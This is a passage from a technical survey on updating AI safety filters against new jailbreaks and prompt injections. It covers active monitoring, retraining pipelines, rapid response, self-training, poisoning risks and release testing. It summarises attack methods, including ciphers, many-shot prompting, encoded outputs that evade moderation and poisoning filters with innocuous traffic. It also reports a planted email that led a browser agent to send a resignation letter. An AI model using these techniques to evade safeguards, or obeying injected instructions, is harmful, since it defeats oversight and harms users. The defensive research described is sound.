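| Attack type | Active monitoring | Detector trained on labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

The attacks here are "unseen" in a stronger sense than in most tests, because active monitoring isn't trained on any prompts, though Piet and colleagues did use well-known jailbreaks to choose the ten harmful requests. The test is fairly narrow because its thousands of prompts contain only 56 different exploits (32 AutoDAN strings and 24 GCG strings), each paired with 50 payloads. Most of the remaining misses occurred because the language model couldn't separate the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish.

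False alarms have two main causes. Mistral isn't thoroughly trained to refuse, so it sometimes answers a harmful request that contains no jailbreak. The moderation tool also reacts to words such as "wound" in harmless answers. While preparing their harmless data, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 real chatbot prompts (roughly 0.27%), counting only those that drew a toxic answer from Mistral. If jailbreaks were that common, about one alarm in five would be correct at a 1% false positive rate. That is accurate enough for the use they suggest, which is bringing possible new threats to human analysts.

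The amount of computing needed depends on the moderation check, because only prompts whose answers it flags as harmful go on to the ten trials. In the researchers' tests, the moderation tool wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless answers. At that rate, a million harmless requests would require about 114,000 extra answers from the small model, ten for each of the 11,400 requests wrongly flagged.

Active monitoring can miss attacks in new delivery formats. If an attack asks for an encoded answer that the moderation tool can't read, the tool finds nothing harmful and the process stops there. If the request uses a format that the guarded model understands but Mistral doesn't, the ten trials will fail and the jailbreak will look harmless. Running the trials on a copy of the guarded model would fix the second problem but cost more. Monitoring would still raise the alarm only after the first harmful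 answer, so it can limit how often attackers reuse a method but can't prevent its first success.

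## Retraining the filter before and after a new attack appears

When an operator notices a new attack, a hand-written rule may block the exact wording within hours, but catching rewordings usually requires retraining the filter on examples of the attack. Operators can also generate attacks themselves and train the filter on them before anyone else sends them.

### From the first report to a new version

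A full repair has eight steps, each with its own causes of delay:

1. Collect examples of the attack from user reports, bug bounties, public forums and stored requests. Examples are scarce while few people use the attack.
2. Confirm that the attack is real. Somebody has to read the examples, and most of what a novelty alarm flags is harmless.
3. Label the examples. Reviewers may disagree about borderline ones.
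4. Generate variants, so that the filter trains on thousands of examples instead of a few dozen. The model that writes them must be able to write in the attack's format.
5. Retrain the filter. The time depends mostly on its size and the amount of data.
6. Test the new version for lost detections and new false alarms. This takes thousands of harmless examples.
7. Release it. Customers who run their own copy may install it late.
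8. Watch for attempts that still get through. If the attack is rare, it takes a long time to see whether the repair worked.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how long several of these steps take for a 1.7-billion-parameter filter from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen security company that employs some of the researchers. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a threat and preparing a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in 5 hours, and checking and selecting these takes another 3. Retraining takes 6 hours, for a total of 16. Two of the six threats they report in detail needed an extra training stage that added 8 hours. When the team did the same work by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle at most four a month.

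The exposure window is longer than 16 to 24 hours because that count starts once staff have the examples and excludes the release review.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives longer times for the company's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the report's response plan, staff can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, but an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new defence that takes weeks to months. The choice of response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, how much work the repair takes, and how the repair would affect legitimate users.

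To collect attacks early, the company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets. It also plans to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty hunters' traffic, which it knows contains attacks, to check whether the classifiers detect them.

When several jailbreaks are reported at once, staff have to decide which to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that could help, although its stated purpose is to give developers and governments a common vocabulary. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw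 would have been serious in December 2021, but it would add nothing today because scanners already find that flaw.

### One example and a thousand variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) first set out this approach for jailbreaks. Other researchers had broken even strong new defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues measured how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

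They used six published attack strategies. In two of them, a second language model writes the attack, either by revising a single prompt or by steering a conversation over several turns. Of the other four, one hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, one asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing, one fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and one puts the request in a cipher.

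In the hardest setting, the defender saw one successful jailbreak from each strategy. A language model then summarised how each example worked and wrote 1,000 imitations of it for different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation.

They tried five defences that use these examples:

- A language model writes search patterns that match the text of the attacks.
- A simple classifier learns from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each prompt.
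- The filter receives the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt.
- The system adds a protective passage to the user's prompt.
- The developer retrains the filter, here Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the attacks and on harmless chats.

Retraining worked best. Averaged over three guarded models, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks from the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants the defender had not seen. Search patterns also worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against the variants than retraining did.

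When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the observed jailbreaks alone, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a more capable model to generate the attempts also helped, though less consistently.

The false positive results are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues chose the retrained filter's threshold to keep refusals near their original level, and refusals of harmless chats rose only slightly. But the harmless chats in training and testing both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to that collection. Ordinary chats also contain few ciphers or other attack formats, so the test gives little evidence of how often the filter would refuse a harmless puzzle written in cipher.

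Ming and colleagues also generate harmless examples in the attack's format. A language model derives rewriting rules from the 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique and applies the rules to plain requests that already have labels. A harmless request stays harmless in the new format, so the filter can't simply learn to flag the format.

Retraining Sangfor's filter fixed a problem that was mostly false alarms, although it looked like a new attack. Before retraining, the filter caught 97.4% of role-play jailbreaks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. Afterwards, it caught 97.7% of the jailbreaks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless role-play.

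### Unseen variants and new strategies

Peng and colleagues' unseen variants are an easier test than a new strategy would be, because the filter had already trained on many attacks built on the same idea as each variant. For the cipher strategy, the filter trained on two codes and was tested on a third, Morse code. For the strategy that hides requests inside a task, the task changed from completing a table or a program to completing a paragraph. For the strategy that fills the prompt with examples, the variant only added more examples.

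The strategies also overlap. The variant of the multi-turn attack encoded its messages, and the filter had already trained on encoded messages from the cipher strategy. Nobody designed the variants after seeing what the retrained filter blocked. Testing the filter on a new strategy would mean training it on five of the six strategies and measuring its miss rate on the sixth.

Ming and colleagues' results include this kind of test because they report each version's score on threats it had not yet been trained on. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, in the order Sangfor added the threats.

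| Threat | Original filter | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

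Training on five other threats raised the filter's score for mathematical symbols by about 11 points, and training on that threat itself raised it by another 28. Retraining therefore helped somewhat with threats still to come, but much less than training on examples of them. The extra training stage in the role-play round raised the scores for all five threats already in the training data, but lowered the score for mathematical symbols, which the filter had not yet trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7.

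The gains carried over to other versions of the same technique. The final filter scored between 92 and 97 on three test sets that Ming and colleagues built from published attack methods. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' results on unseen variants.

From April to June 2026, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without handing the work back to staff, in the sense that a new version of the filter reached the score required for release. Reaching that score is not the same as a measured drop in successful attacks on customers. The one failure was on an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate training examples write such languages poorly, so the examples were poor. Like filtering, generating variants works only for formats that the developer's own models can handle.

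*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives some evidence that a defence may not need examples of each attack format. It describes a defence that adjusts selected components inside the guarded model. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when it was also trained on two families of jailbreaks. The extra training may have added little because the defence, like an activation probe, can draw on what the guarded model already recognises. Both versions had an over-refusal rate of about 10%, which would be high for a public service.

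### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks by labelling prompts itself. People labelled the first month of data. After that, the current version of the detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers retrained it on all the data collected so far, treating its labels as correct.

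At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detection rose from 95.8% without retraining to 99.7%. Retraining every week on true labels also gave 99.7%. The exact gain is uncertain because the detection rate without retraining varied between runs.

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of each week's jailbreaks resembled those of earlier weeks, so the detector labelled nearly all of them correctly. Retraining on these labels then extended what it could recognise just enough to label the next week's jailbreaks. The data is favourable to this method because popular exploits recur for months.

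Self-training did much worse when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The detector then couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught at 0.3%.

| Retraining interval | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

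When the detector was retrained less often, training on its own labels no longer helped, but training on true labels still did. Smaller detectors also gained little from their own labels, even with a full month of initial human labels. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector with about a third as many parameters raised its detection rate from 93.5% to 94.6% using its own labels, compared with 99.7% using true labels. Self-training matched human labelling only with the larger detector, a full month of initial labels and frequent updates.

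Self-training would fail if a new format appeared abruptly. The self-trained detector caught only 14% of successful attacks from GCG, an automated attack absent from its training data. Suppose 1,000 attacks in a new format arrive in one week and the detector flags 14% of them. Self-training then adds 140 examples labelled harmful and 860 labelled harmless. If the format is what these examples have in common, the detector learns that the format is usually harmless, and it may catch fewer than 14% the following week.

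Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring, which recognises jailbreaks by their effects, to find new types, and having analysts add labelled examples of each. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% produced harmful answers, and active monitoring could detect three quarters of those.

### Wrong and planted labels

Attackers can cause similar errors deliberately, which is called data poisoning. With self-training, they don't need access to the labels, because anyone who can send requests can influence the training data. An attacker might send a lot of innocuous text in an unusual format until the filter learns to treat the format as ordinary, then send harmful requests in it. Others might mention a competitor's product in obvious attacks to try to make the filter block its name. Piet and colleagues found no harmful feedback of this kind in their main test, but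 they assume that attackers are unaware of the detector or don't adapt to it.

Importing public data carries the same risk. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for new jailbreak datasets on a schedule, such as weekly, and selects them partly by popularity. The defence then extracts the prompts and adds them to its knowledge bases without human review. Updates therefore take little work, but popularity can be faked, and a popular dataset may have poor labels. When Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in a public collection, only about 900 were reusable jailbreaks. The rest included one-off role-play stories, plain harmful requests and harmless prompts.

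For this reason, Ming and colleagues have staff confirm the examples at the start of each round, before any model generates data from them, so one planted example shouldn't lead to thousands more. An operator can also limit how many training examples come from a single account, and test each version of the filter on a human-labelled set that no incoming data can enter.

### Which items people should label

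Malware analysts have the same problem, because far more new programs arrive each day than they can examine. One approach is to reject the classifier's label when a program is unfamiliar. Transcend, a method Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, compares each new program with the training examples of the class the classifier assigned to it. It calculates the share of those examples that fit the class no better than the new program does, much like the p-value in Persist-3. If that share is too low, the system rejects the label and an analyst can look at the program.

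This is different from checking whether the classifier's score is close to its threshold, because a classifier can confidently score a new attack as harmless even when the attack is unlike anything in its training data. Rejection catches some of these cases, but the operator still has to block or pass each rejected request while it waits for review. If a harmless new format becomes popular, analysts may also receive more rejected requests than they can label.

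When staff can label only a fixed number of items, active learning picks the ones that should improve the classifier most, often those it is least certain about. Suppose staff at the invented service from earlier, which gets 100 attacks among a million daily requests, can label 500 requests a day. A random 500 would contain an attack about once every 20 days. If the 10,000 requests that the filter is least certain about include 20 attacks, a random 500 of those requests would contain one attack a day on average.

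Some of the budget should go to requests that the filter confidently passes but that differ from its training data. Ming and colleagues group such requests into clusters and send a cluster to staff once it contains at least 30. A reviewer can then judge a possible new threat from several similar examples at once.

Uncertain examples help only if their labels are right, and a detector is most likely to mislabel the examples it is least certain about. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about, using the detector's own labels, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. With only the least certain tenth, it fell to 96.8%. A detector they never retrained reached 98.0%.

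Even with checked labels, training only on difficult examples can distort a filter. In Ming and colleagues' gambling test, one filter was trained only on the new examples that the previous version got wrong or was unsure about. It caught 89.9% of harmful requests and flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. Adding back some easy examples improved these rates to 98.9% and 1.5%. Training on this mixture also worked slightly better than training on all 4,000 new examples, and it used about a third less data.

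### Training on attacks before anyone sends them

Developers can search for new attacks themselves instead of waiting for attackers to use them. In automated red-teaming, a program writes attacks, tests them on the developer's own system and learns from the results. The developer then trains the filter on the attacks that worked.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a program for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can act for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. The model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The model then revises the attack, often several times, before submitting a final version. The record gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders,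 who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

In one test, the program planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the email's instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. The company also trained a new version of the agent against these kinds of attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI says it aims to stay ahead of outside attackers and materially reduce the risk, but it doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely. Because the training changed the agent itself, it is only indirect evidence about retraining a separate filter.

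*DARWIN* (2026) applies the idea to a filter, training it continuously on attacks from an automated attacker that also evolves. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful examples across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. Because the benchmarks already existed and the figure covers only harmful examples, it is weak evidence of how well the filter catches new attack strategies or how often it raises false alarms.

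Attacks written by a language model may also be less new than they look. *GuardNet*'s developers generated training data with a language model, which let them control the mix of attack types. They acknowledge that the model may have reproduced attacks already in circulation, so they also tested the filter on 200 prompts from a separate benchmark. If the same model generates both the training and test data, the test may measure little more than how well the filter recognises that model's style.

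Developers can also train the filter on varied formats before an attack appears, by converting labelled requests, both harmful and harmless, into many languages, encodings and layouts. This takes little effort when software can do the conversion without changing the meaning, and it doesn't require an example of a real attack. But like decoding, it covers only formats that somebody has thought of.

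### Keeping older detections

Training a filter on a new attack also changes the weights it uses for older ones, so it can get worse at handling them, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured this in a small filter that they updated with about 50 examples of one new attack type at a time. After each update, they tested the filter on ordinary prompts without jailbreaks.

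Retraining all the filter's parameters gave a median F1 of 0.80 on the ordinary prompts. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, gave 0.85. Both methods caught 100% of the new attacks in the median case.

A filter that flagged every ordinary prompt would also have an F1 of about 0.80, with "harmful" as the class to detect, because 640 of those prompts were harmful and only 314 were harmless. Full retraining may have left a filter that flagged almost everything, which would explain its perfect score on attacks.

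Yang and colleagues also trained one filter on ten attack types in turn. When they stopped each update early, the filter caught all the attacks of eight types, 92% of attacks in Zulu and 86% of encoded attacks. They tested each type just after training on it, so the results don't show whether the filter still recognised the first type after learning the tenth. The attacks were ones that their own novelty detector had already caught, and the tests contained no harmless prompts in the same formats.

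Ming and colleagues avoid much of the forgetting by training each version from the same base model on all the data they have kept so far. After five more rounds, the F1 for classical Chinese had fallen only from 96.7 to 96.2. General performance was less steady. In the gambling round, the score on one public moderation benchmark fell by 4 points, though later versions recovered most of the loss. The drawback is that the training set grows with every round, although they slow this growth by selecting only 50% to 70% of the examples in each new batch.

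### Deciding whether to release a new version

An operator should keep an archive of old attacks, hold some examples of each type out of training, and test every new version of the filter on them before release. Ming and colleagues release a version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because they compare each version with the one before, a filter could lose 5 points on an earlier threat in each of six rounds, 30 in total, without breaking the rule. That didn't happen in their six rounds, but comparing each version with the best earlier score would limit the total loss to 5 points.

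Requiring a minimum F1 score still allows too many false positives. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a filter that catches every attack can flag 10.5% of the harmless ones and still have an F1 of 95. The operator should set a separate limit on false positives in ordinary traffic, and another for harmless requests that resemble the new attack.

The archive covers only known attacks, so the operator should also keep one format out of training as a check. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports such a test for a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When one of four attack families was left out of training each time, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms. Each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the actual false positive rate could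 be as high as 0.3%. All four families also pursue the same narrow goal, so a check for a general filter should leave out attacks that differ more from those in training.

Leaving a known attack format out of the released filter's training data would expose users to that format. The operator can instead train one copy without the format for testing and another on all the data for release. If staff repeatedly choose training settings by their results on the same held-out format, it stops being a fair test of how the filter handles new formats, so staff should hold out a different one from time to time.

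Some problems appear only in real traffic, so the operator can first run the new version alongside the old one without letting it block anything, and have people review a sample of the requests on which the two disagree. If the new version still causes trouble after release, staff need to be able to restore the old version, its threshold and its training data. Ming and colleagues start each version from the same base model, which makes this easier because a discarded round of training doesn't affect the next one. The restored version will again miss the attacks it missed before, so any temporary rule against the new attack should stay in place until the replacement has been shown to work.
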